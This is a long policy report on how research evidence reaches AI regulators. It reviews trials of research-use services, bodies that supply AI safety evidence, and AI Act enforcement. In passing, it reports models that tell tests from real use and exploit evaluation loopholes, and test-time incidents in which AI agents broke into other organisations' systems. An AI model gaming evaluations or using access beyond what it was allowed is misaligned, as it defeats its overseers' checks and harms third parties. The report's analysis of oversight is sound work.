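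After seeing a result, officials typically moved their estimate towards it, and moved further when the study was large. There was little sign that they accepted only results that suited their earlier view. But about a quarter did not change their estimate, and the group as a whole seemed to give sample size less weight than a statistical model of ideal learning would predict. They made their new estimates within minutes, in a private exercise where nothing was at stake for their town.

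The convention experiment provides some evidence that changes in belief can last. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked mayors and municipal tax officials how much a reminder letter would improve tax compliance. Where the mayor had attended the session, both mayors' and tax officials' estimates were about 20% closer to the figure presented there. The officials had probably learned it from the mayors or their printed briefs. Information might spread the same way within an AI regulator if the person who receives a brief is not the one who drafts the decision.

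Such services may also raise people's opinion of research in general, but this is less useful to a regulator with a specific case. In Congress, staff whose offices had worked with researchers rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues than other staff did, but no more valuable for shaping a policy directly. SPIRIT participants' confidence in their ability to use research rose by 1.58 points on a scale with a maximum of 35 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 3.05), but they valued research no more than before. Neither survey tested whether people could tell a good study from a bad one.

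### Citing research

The congressional service resembled a rapid-response service. A staff member interviewed each office about its priorities on child and family policy, then matched the office with a team of researchers who could answer questions, write briefs or comment on a draft bill. Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned 96 offices to receive either this help or publicly available research materials. They then read the bills that the offices introduced over the next six months. Of these, 405 were about children and families, and 108 of those contained research language.

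The share of offices that introduced at least one child or family bill with research language was 23.3% higher with the service, although the results section gives no margin of error. The service did not make offices more likely to introduce a child or family bill of any kind. A bigger problem is that a bill counted as using research language if it either referred to scientific findings or called for new studies, so a legislator who only added a clause requiring a study would have counted as a success. The trial shows that outside help can change what legislators write, but not that they wrote better laws.

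*Bills with research language more likely to advance through legislative process*, a 2022 report on work at Penn State, suggests that wording might affect whether a bill advances. Bills containing terms for types of research, such as "clinical trial", were 65% more likely to get out of committee. But this was an association, and a well-staffed office with many allies may be better at both finding research and passing bills. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, a later article about the congressional service, nevertheless calls such approaches "experimentally proven effective", which is fair if "effective" means changing the wording of bills. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, turned to state legislators but again measured language, this time the legislators' use of research in public discourse.

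People may also cite research more without letting it influence them. SPIRIT produced no overall rise in self-reported research use. Only tactical use, meaning the use of research to persuade others, clearly rose, with odds five times higher. There was no clear rise in the use of research to understand an issue or to write the content of a policy. If that pattern is real, it should worry anyone setting up a service for a regulator, because staff may become better at defending their decisions without making different ones. But the confidence interval for tactical use ran from 1.46 to 17.39, and Williamson and colleagues tested about 20 outcomes, so the increase could be due to chance.

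### Changing a decision

The strongest evidence of a changed decision comes from the Brazilian study of tax reminders. In towns whose mayor had not been invited to the session, about 32% of respondents said their town sent reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points. With a standard error of 5.3 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points, so the effect could have been large or negligible. Because fewer than four in ten invited mayors attended, an invitation raised the share by only about four points on average.

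The finding relies on what officials said over the phone, but several details make it more credible. The interviewers did not know which mayors had been invited. Tax officials, who had less reason to please the organisers, gave similar answers to the mayors. The session also had no effect on another common policy, financial incentives for paying tax, so it probably didn't just make mayors keener to collect tax by any means. The experiment can't show whether the research itself mattered. Some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters existed, and a recommendation from the same trusted hosts, without the research, might have worked as well.

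Dobbins and colleagues also measured something close to decisions by counting how many of 11 features of childhood obesity prevention programmes each department had in place. Good reviews supported all 11, which included goal-setting and family involvement. One group of departments received access to a website of reviews. A second group also received seven weekly emails, each linking to a relevant review with a short summary. A third received the website, the emails and the broker. Compared with the website group, departments that received the emails without a broker gained 1.67 programme features (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 2.97), while departments with a broker gained none.

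This result is weaker than it looks, though it has encouraged the view that a well-aimed email works better than a broker. The email group started about one feature behind the others, and groups that start low often catch up on a second measurement whatever happens in between. It rose from roughly 5.5 features to 6.9, while the website group slipped from 6.5 to 6.2. The broker group received the same emails, so it should also have improved if the emails were so effective. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that the extra activities may have diluted the message or slowed decisions, but chance is also a plausible explanation.

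Officials can know and believe that something works and still not do it. DellaVigna and colleagues followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with a behavioural science unit. Each trial tested a small change to a message, such as a simpler letter about unpaid fines. Conditions for using the research were nearly ideal, because the evidence was local, the changes were cheap and city staff had helped design them. Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested change in 27% of cases.

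How well a change had worked made little difference to whether cities adopted it. They adopted 30% of the changes that had a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25% of those that had appeared to backfire. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third to 38% in the top third, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial mattered much more. Cities kept the improved version in 14 of the 21 cases where they had, but in only six of the 52 where the trial introduced a new message. That gap was 55 percentage points, while academics and behavioural specialists had expected 11. It persisted when the researchers compared messages within the same city, and they attribute it mainly to organisational inertia. A city can easily reword a letter it already sends every month, but it has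 to find staff and set up a routine for a new one. City employees who had not adopted a successful change said they most needed leaders to make it a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence among the least helpful remedies.

The cities in this comparison were not randomly assigned to have existing letters. But DellaVigna and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the Brazilian data. Research seemed to persuade a larger share of the towns that already sent taxpayers some kind of message.

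### Why some trials found nothing

The main outcome in the Canadian trial was staff's answer to a single question about how far they had considered research in a recent decision, from one ("not at all") to seven ("completely"). The broker group improved by 0.09 points less than the website group, with a confidence interval from 0.78 points less to 0.60 more. Three explanations are consistent with the data.

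Weak uptake is the most obvious explanation. Almost a third of the departments assigned to a broker used the service only partly or not at all. One full-time broker served 30 of the assigned departments for a year, and Dobbins and colleagues wonder whether the service was intensive enough.

The measure was also poor. Departments started at about 5.4 out of seven, which left little room for improvement, and most people in public health know that they are supposed to use research. The trial team concluded that the question was probably too vague to produce reliable answers. SPIRIT's researchers developed a way to assess how staff had used research in actual policy documents, but such documents can take over a year to write, too long for the study to detect a change. In a paper in *Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, Long, Green and colleagues describe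 tools for measuring research use in policy as still emerging, and note that methods can depend heavily on the setting.

The broker may also have made no difference. The trial makes a large average benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one, such as about one extra programme feature per department. The broker may also have helped only some departments. The broker group gained the most programme features where staff said their organisation placed little value on research. It lost some where staff said their organisation valued research highly. That would make sense if brokers mostly teach people to do what departments keen on research already do. But this pattern comes from splitting 108 departments, 20 of which had dropped out by the end, into small groups, so I would not design a service around it.

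Larger reviews don't settle whether these services change what decision-makers do, because they include few trials. The systematic review *The effectiveness of knowledge translation strategies used in public health* included five randomised trials, and only one, a Canadian trial, found a significant change in practice. Williamson and colleagues cite a review of efforts to increase research use in policy agencies between 2001 and 2016. It found 22 evaluations, of which three were randomised with a control group.

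Few evaluations exist, even though many organisations do this work. A survey by Oliver and colleagues found 513 organisations running 1,923 activities to connect researchers with policymakers, according to Government Science and Engineering's *What works to promote academic policy engagement* (2022). The full account, *What works to promote research-policy engagement* (Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), calls the activities "mostly poorly described, specified, and evaluated" and warns that this can do harm by wasting time and increasing competition for officials' attention.

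More recent evaluations don't always address decisions. *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators* assessed training for a Texas version of the congressional service. Researchers rated their own knowledge higher afterwards, for example on how to contact a legislator's office, but these ratings are little evidence of what legislators did. Mäkelä, Boaz and Oliver (2025), in *The Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE) programme in England*, used mixed methods to evaluate a programme that supports contact between universities and policymakers. Mixed methods can help explain how a programme works, but without a comparison group it is harder to tell what would have happened anyway.

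### From mayors and legislators to a regulator

Research that shifts beliefs probably changes fewer decisions at a regulator than among mayors or legislators, because a regulator's officials have less freedom to act on what they believe. A Brazilian mayor can decide to send reminder letters, and a member of Congress can put almost anything in a bill. An official at the AI Office may believe everything in a brief and still lack a legal basis for the step it seems to support.

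On the other hand, a legal procedure may remove some of the inertia that stopped US cities from acting. The AI Office already has to process alerts by a deadline, so it doesn't need a new routine to use a brief. By analogy with the city letters, evidence should have more influence on the content of an information request the office is already preparing than on a proposal for a new kind of inspection. Dobbins and colleagues also cite research in which policymakers made more use of technology assessments that they had requested and received while still deciding, which is the position of an official with an open alert.

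Legal duties also make citations a worse measure of success. SPIRIT's survey had a category for "imposed" use, where staff use research to meet an organisational requirement. Crowley and colleagues mention that some scholars think direct use of evidence is uncommon unless a statute requires it. A regulator that has to justify its decisions will probably cite research whether or not an intermediary exists, so counting citations would make almost any service look successful.

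The evidence is also different. The mayors heard about six studies of a cheap policy that few people had reason to oppose. The AI official has a preprint and a system card with conflicting findings, and must deal with a company that has a lot to lose. No trial described here tested how officials respond to conflicting technical findings about a product they regulate. DellaVigna and colleagues' review of earlier work lists the trial closest in subject, which gave Pakistani deputy ministers training on AI. It measured their support for AI in policy, which is an attitude rather than a decision.

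A regulator could collect better evidence from its own service. Officials could record what they intended to do before reading a brief, as the Ugandan users did. The service could then offer a follow-up call with a broker on a random half of requests. Comparing officials' plans with the steps they took, with and without the offer of a call, would show whether offering calls changed decisions. An office that handles a dozen alerts a year would need several years to detect anything but a very large effect.

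## Which bodies already supply AI safety evidence to governments?

An official in Kampala who needed research quickly could phone the Makerere service and agree a date for the answer. The AI Office official with the disputed preprint can turn to larger, better-known bodies, but few of them were set up to answer such requests. The International AI Safety Report, a United Nations scientific panel and a working group that advised California's governor summarise other people's research. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart run their own tests of AI models. These five bodies differ in who asks the question, who writes the answer, who decides when experts disagree, how long the answer takes and whether anyone has to respond to it.

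### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. The UK government commissioned the report and houses its secretariat in the AI Security Institute, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

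The governments' request was broad, so the writers decide most of what to cover. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the writing team had full discretion over the content. After consulting widely, the team limited the second edition to emerging risks, meaning those that arise with the most capable models, and left out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. The 2025 edition covers privacy.

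More than 30 people write the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and three groups then review a combined draft: an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The industry reviewers in 2026 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which develop the kind of models the report assesses. The writers use the comments they think appropriate, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, so reviewers such as China's nominee or OpenAI's representatives can't remove a sentence they object to.

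The writers can work faster and more freely because governments don't have to approve the report. But this also means no government has formally agreed to the findings, and the report states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The official could cite it as the work of respected scientists, but couldn't tell a developer that the EU had endorsed its findings.

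The advisory panel gives only technical feedback, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations. It aims to help policymakers with what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Some readers find recommendations in the report anyway. IISD, for example, put "recommends solutions" in its headline and wrote that the report recommends layering several approaches to managing risk. The claim that several safeguards protect better than one is a technical finding, but readers can easily take it as advice that regulators should require several.

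Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, and the whole process took about a year. The team also publishes shorter Key Updates between editions. *Second key update* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes one on technical safeguards and risk management that appeared in November 2025, less than three months before the full second edition. Key Updates shorten the wait, but officials still can't choose the subject. The page also names Australia's member of the advisory panel, a research director at the national science agency, whom Australian officials could contact.

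The report could still help the official with the alert. The 2026 edition warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The official could ask the developer whether it checked for this. But a report on the whole field can't settle whether one academic team's result about one model is right.

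### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members first met in March 2026 and published their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, a few days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights, culture and child safety, so it is much broader than the International AI Safety Report. The panel's main warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

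The General Assembly asked the panel to summarise existing research on AI's risks, opportunities and impacts every year. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how governments disagreed about how much they should steer it after that. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel that might let governments influence it. Oweke is not neutral, since he had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, but he treats the problem as a dilemma, because scientists lose credibility if governments interfere with them and are ignored by governments if they don't address their priorities. Oweke's "political legitimacy" therefore combines two of Cash and colleagues' tests, legitimacy and relevance.

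The international panels on climate change and biodiversity deal with this by giving governments specific jobs. Governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. A full cycle takes six to seven years for climate change and three for biodiversity, and political disputes have made the climate summaries harder to approve. An AI report that took that long would probably describe models that hardly anyone still used.

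The UN's AI panel avoids those delays by keeping governments at a distance, but its founding resolution did not say how it should set its rules of procedure. In the climate and biodiversity panels, a meeting of all member states sets these rules, which cover conflicts of interest, the approval of reports and how to make decisions. If the UN panel requires nearly all of its 40 members to agree on a finding, an official can put a lot of weight on it, but the absence of a finding might only mean that a few members objected. If a bare majority is enough, an official has reason to give findings less weight and omissions more.

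Governments agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, although four of its 40 members work mainly for such companies. They also wanted UN agencies to provide only administrative support, because those agencies compete with one another for money and influence over AI policy.

Between its annual reports, the panel can publish thematic briefs on fast-moving issues. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that these receive less scientific scrutiny, so the panel will trade some checking for speed, as rapid reviews do. The briefs are the closest thing the panel has to a rapid-response product, but they are meant to inform the public. They would help an official with a two-week deadline only if the panel had happened to choose the right subject in advance. The next annual report is for the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027.

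### California's working group

In September 2024, the month he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked three senior figures from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to prepare a report on governing generative AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared as a draft in March 2025 and in final form in June, nine months after the request.

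The group had to work out what the governor wanted. Its report states that it decided to concentrate on the most capable models and leave out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of data centres. Makerere's staff settle the scope by talking to the official first.

The group was unusually open about criticism. Twenty-four outside experts reviewed the draft, and the three leaders then used a standard form to collect comments from other disciplines and sectors. The final report has a chapter that summarises the criticisms and explains what changed. The three leaders still made the final decisions, but readers can see what people objected to. An intermediary working for a regulator could keep the same kind of record with little effort.

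Like the International AI Safety Report, the California report takes no position on particular legislation, but it comes closer to giving advice. Its eight principles together favour requiring developers to publish information about their systems, protecting whistleblowers, encouraging independent evaluations and creating a system for reporting harmful events. The report calls the principles a package. Pielke's honest broker would have set out several packages, including some that were less demanding for developers.

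Bommasani and colleagues argue that the science of testing AI is too immature to give priority to randomised trials, as fields such as medicine often do. They say policymakers should also use simulations and historical comparisons, for example with the regulation of consumer products and energy. They also recommend policies that generate evidence, such as requiring companies to disclose their tests, so that later decisions are better informed. Such a rule would directly benefit intermediaries, which can only summarise what somebody has disclosed.

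California's frontier AI law, SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. All three measures fit the report's principles. The report also favoured independent evaluations, but the law does not require developers to commission them. The overlap makes it plausible that the report influenced the law but doesn't show how much, because SB 1047 already contained similar measures and the report mentions comparable bills in Illinois and New York.

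The reports also have people in common. Bengio reviewed the California draft and later issued a message with the journalist Maria Ressa on the release of the UN panel's report. Bommasani and Singer, California's lead writers, joined the writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report. An official who finds the same conclusion in all three reports should not count it as three independent confirmations.

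### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the UK government's science department. Its staff test models for abilities such as hacking, often before release. It is therefore mainly a producer of evidence and only secondarily an intermediary. If it tested the model in the disputed preprint, the official would have a third result to reconcile.

The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. It relies on their goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access only after 17 days, which is longer than the AI Office has to process an alert. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic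 expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times also reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, and an opposition leader raised this with the prime minister in Parliament.

The AI Security Institute publishes some of its findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests, was its first public analysis of trends in AI capabilities. One of its individual studies found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, had about the same hacking ability as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A regulator could use the newer estimate to judge how long a restriction on a closed model might matter.

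Other findings reach the public only after ministers have acted on them. In April 2026, two British ministers warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new AI models could find weaknesses in computer systems, a job that used to require rare expertise. The government's announcement, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (WiredGov, 2026), cited the institute's analysis of Mythos, an Anthropic model. Ministers had apparently used the test result within government before passing its message on to companies.

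A clearer example is the AI Security Institute's (2026) four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November. His office published it the next day, and he told a committee of MPs that day that the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*).

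The letter drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations, according to a summary by Inc. Russia, a business magazine. It cited Anthropic's figure that Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The institute acknowledged that many of the figures were the developers' own assessments and that a shortage of computing power or training data might slow progress. The letter therefore did much of what a good evidence brief should do, and it was short and arrived in time for a particular event. It doesn't show that an official can ask for such a brief and get it by an agreed date.

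Burnham's warning also drew on the institute's measurements of hacking ability. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete unaided had been doubling every eight months, and by February was doubling in under five. A prime minister can repeat this finding in one sentence, which helps explain why an institute that runs its own tests has more influence than a 150-page report. But the official at the AI Office needs to know about one model, which can't be judged from a trend across many models.

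Requests from Parliament have had mixed results. In a letter of 7 September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, complained that the institute had not confirmed a meeting almost two months after the committee requested one. The AI minister took 13 days to answer a written question in February about how departments were preparing for a loss of control over AI. The reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), referred to the institute's research. That was reasonably quick, but the minister could choose what to include. The committee's wait doesn't tell us how quickly the institute helps a government department, because requesting a meeting is different from asking a research question.

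Some questions from MPs would also need a lot of work before researchers could answer them. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test, a Commons committee asked the government whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient, according to a letter published by UK Parliament. Researchers could establish what the companies had promised and whether they had kept their promises, but ministers and Parliament must decide what counts as "sufficient". A rapid-response service would separate the factual question from the political one before starting work.

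The institute's role is growing. The government announced another £120 million for it in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. Inc. Russia reports that the institute also plans to publish draft voluntary standards for the industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could be an honest broker internationally because it belongs to neither AI superpower. That role would be difficult to combine with writing standards, since drafting a standard means choosing one of the options that an honest broker would set out.

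### The US centre and the national security agencies

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The president ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

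Besides CAISI, other American agencies assess models and hold some of the most important powers. Under an executive order of June 2026, a small group of national security officials is building classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models reach the threshold, and the order asks participating developers to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before any release to trusted partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same director sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so no technical expert outside the process can catch a mistake. It proposes using government-funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, as independent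 assessors.

Outsiders know even less about a second arrangement. On 3 August, the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start. CBS News later reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished.

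Although these arrangements are voluntary, the government has influenced when companies release models. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government wanted time to assess the model, then released it to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models because of their hacking abilities. None of the three report-writing groups can delay a release to gather evidence. But outsiders can't check classified tests, so a regulator in Brussels would learn from a delay like OpenAI's that American officials had concerns, but little about whether they were justified.

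CAISSI still publishes some tools and guidance. Together with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, it issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break the rules during training or testing. It also worked with Scale AI, a private company, on DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The test's developers withhold its data so that companies can't train their models on it. Withholding the data makes the results more trustworthy, but it would be awkward for a regulator that has to show a company the evidence against it.

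CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems operate, and members of Congress began asking why in August. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story, adds that CAISSI has had no permanent director since the last one resigned. Losing those reports probably matters more to the AI Office than the new guidance does, because the reports dealt with specific systems.

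The centre's relationship with the White House has changed too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings, while others expect closer contact to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. In either case, the questions the centre is asked to answer are increasingly likely to come from the White House.

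### Could a regulator ask any of them a question?

| Body | Who sets the question | Who writes | Who has the last word | Time to an answer | Must anyone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments in outline, writers in detail | More than 30 independent experts | Writers and chair | About a year, with shorter updates between | No |
| UN panel | General Assembly in outline, panel in detail | 40 experts | The panel | Four months for the first report, then yearly | No, but governments discuss the report |
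| California working group | The governor | Academics | Three co-leads | Nine months | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers and the institute | Government staff | The institute | No fixed period | No, but ministers have used its findings |
| CAISSI and US security agencies | The White House and the agencies | Government staff, sometimes with companies | The NSA director, on which models the classified tests cover | Up to 30 days' access to a covered model | No, but officials have asked for limits on releases |

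None of the five appears to answer a regulator's questions on a deadline. The 30-day limit in the American order comes closest, but it covers how long the government can examine a model before its first release and doesn't require anyone to answer a question. Of the bodies that write about AI for governments, only the EU's scientific panel has a formal route to a regulator that must respond within a time limit, and the panel's experts, rather than the regulator, start that process by issuing an alert.

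The five do perform other parts of an intermediary's job, as McMaster Health Forum's guide divides it. The International AI Safety Report is very good at coordination, since it brought more than 100 experts into one process, and its Key Updates are a form of packaging. The UN panel does similar work on a wider range of subjects. California's group was the only one of the three to start from a decision-maker's request, but it had one client and one report to write. None of them has a queue of requests, so they have little need to prioritise.

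The UK institute is the closest to a rapid-response service. It has permanent staff and regular contact with ministers, and it can put a short brief in front of a prime minister. If Burnham's offer to other countries extends to answering their regulators' questions, the institute could become more like one. But it would need a separate team for disputes about its own tests, and the AI Office might hesitate to depend on a body that another government controls.

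Staff at a service for the AI Office in Brussels could start from the International AI Safety Report and the UK institute's published tests, just as Makerere's staff start from existing reviews. They would then search for anything that had appeared since. The people who review the big reports would also be useful experts to call, once somebody had checked which of them worked for the developer in question.

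## How does evidence become a regulatory decision, and how much is enough?

An evidence brief has no legal force in the EU. An official at the AI Office has to turn it into a reason for using a particular power, and the AI Act requires stronger reasons for using more intrusive powers. In the United States, judges would test the evidence behind any federal rule, and some states want outside auditors to do much of the checking. Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should require.

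### From a suspicion to an order

The academics who wrote the disputed preprint can't use the AI Office's general complaints tool to report the model, because the tool excludes the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). A whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, and another channel is for companies that build products on someone else's model. The formal route for a warning from independent experts is the scientific panel, which the Commission set up under Article 68 of the Act.

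The panel's members serve two-year terms in a personal capacity, and no country may have more than three, according to the European Commission. They advise on risks and on how to classify and test models. Bengio is a member, so a panel alert that repeated a finding from the International AI Safety Report would not be entirely independent confirmation of it.

According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that the model belongs in the Act's stricter category, for highly capable models that could cause large-scale harm. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the company.

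"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, and one well-documented preprint might meet it. But an alert also needs a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an unofficial copy of the panel's rules. With all 60 seats filled, that means 31 experts. The preamble to the rules, in Springlex (2025), justifies the vote by the consequences an alert could have for the company. The vote protects companies from an alert based on one expert's hunch, but a panel as divided as the official's two specialists might never send one.

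The next few articles of the Act set out what the office can do about an alert.

| Step | What the office needs to show | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | It needs the information to check whether the company complies | Demand documents and answers |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | The answers were insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigation | Test the model itself or appoint experts to do so |
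| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate; for risk reduction, an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" | Require fixes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | The company broke its duties intentionally or through negligence | Charge up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Commission can request information from a company without an alert or proof of danger, and the panel can ask it to request information the panel needs for its own work. An alert matters more at the next step, because Article 92 specifically mentions alerts as a reason to investigate a systemic risk. After an alert, the office can evaluate the model without first showing that the company's answers were inadequate. It can appoint panel members or other independent experts to do the testing, and it can demand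 access to the model and its source code.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, mentioned recalls at a briefing on 11 September 2026, but only for extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Help Net Security quotes an executive at Veeam, a software company, who expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine would.

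The Act puts no number on any of these thresholds, so an intermediary can tell the official which step the evidence supports, but not that it is "70% of the way" to a recall. Together, the preprint and the system card would easily justify an information request, but not a finding of serious and substantiated concern, because that has to come from an evaluation under Article 92.

The two specialists' disagreement also bears on a legal duty, though neither of them may have noticed. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. If the company stopped testing too soon, it may have broken this duty even if the academics exaggerated the danger. A brief that covered only whether the model is dangerous would leave out this possible breach.

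Evaluations also need people who can carry them out. In a letter before a summit of EU leaders in November 2026, Finland and Estonia called for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary had earlier proposed a team of independent evaluators with security clearance. These governments probably think the EU doesn't have enough of this capacity.

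### The AI Office's first cases

The AI Office had used these powers several times by late November 2026, apparently without a qualified alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November, describes the panel's work since October and mentions no such alert. The panel could still have sent one privately, since its members have signed confidentiality declarations.

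The panel found another way to influence the office. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models entered three other organisations' systems during tests, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called a special meeting of the panel for 9 October. Members then contributed questions to the office's information requests to the two companies. Contributing questions resembles the exchange route in Lavis and colleagues' scheme. The panel does not have to agree that a model poses a concrete risk, but the questions do not trigger a two-week deadline, and outsiders cannot tell which ones came from the experts.

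ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the two companies had answered the office's earlier, more general questions and had reported incidents as the Act requires. But Virkkunen said the office still lacked an overall picture, and it had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. So on 6 November, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe.

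That was 14 weeks after Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July. The office could hardly have found the evidence by itself. Anthropic identified the three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 of its own test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A rapid search of published research would not have found them either.

Even complete evidence might not be enough, because lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) both raised the question. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, according to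 Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

If the Commission is right, the decision depends on where the effects occurred rather than on how capable the model is, so the question about incidents in Europe is more useful than it may look. An intermediary working on these cases would need a lawyer's help to frame the question before it started searching. Otherwise, it might spend its two weeks on hacking ability and leave out where the effects occurred, the one fact the office needed.

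In October, Euronews called the inquiry an investigation. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, telling ECO and other outlets that information requests always come first and investigations could follow.

### When a court examines the evidence

A US federal agency that wanted to require safeguards for every advanced model would first need a statute giving it that power. So far, the federal government has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements for these models. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency would usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and answer the significant ones. It would then have to explain why the evidence justified the final rule.

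A company could then sue. Judges normally look at the record the agency had when it decided, and they can strike down a rule they consider arbitrary or capricious. In 1983, the Supreme Court rejected the road safety agency's decision to drop a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags in cars. The agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. An agency therefore has to justify repealing a rule as well as making one.

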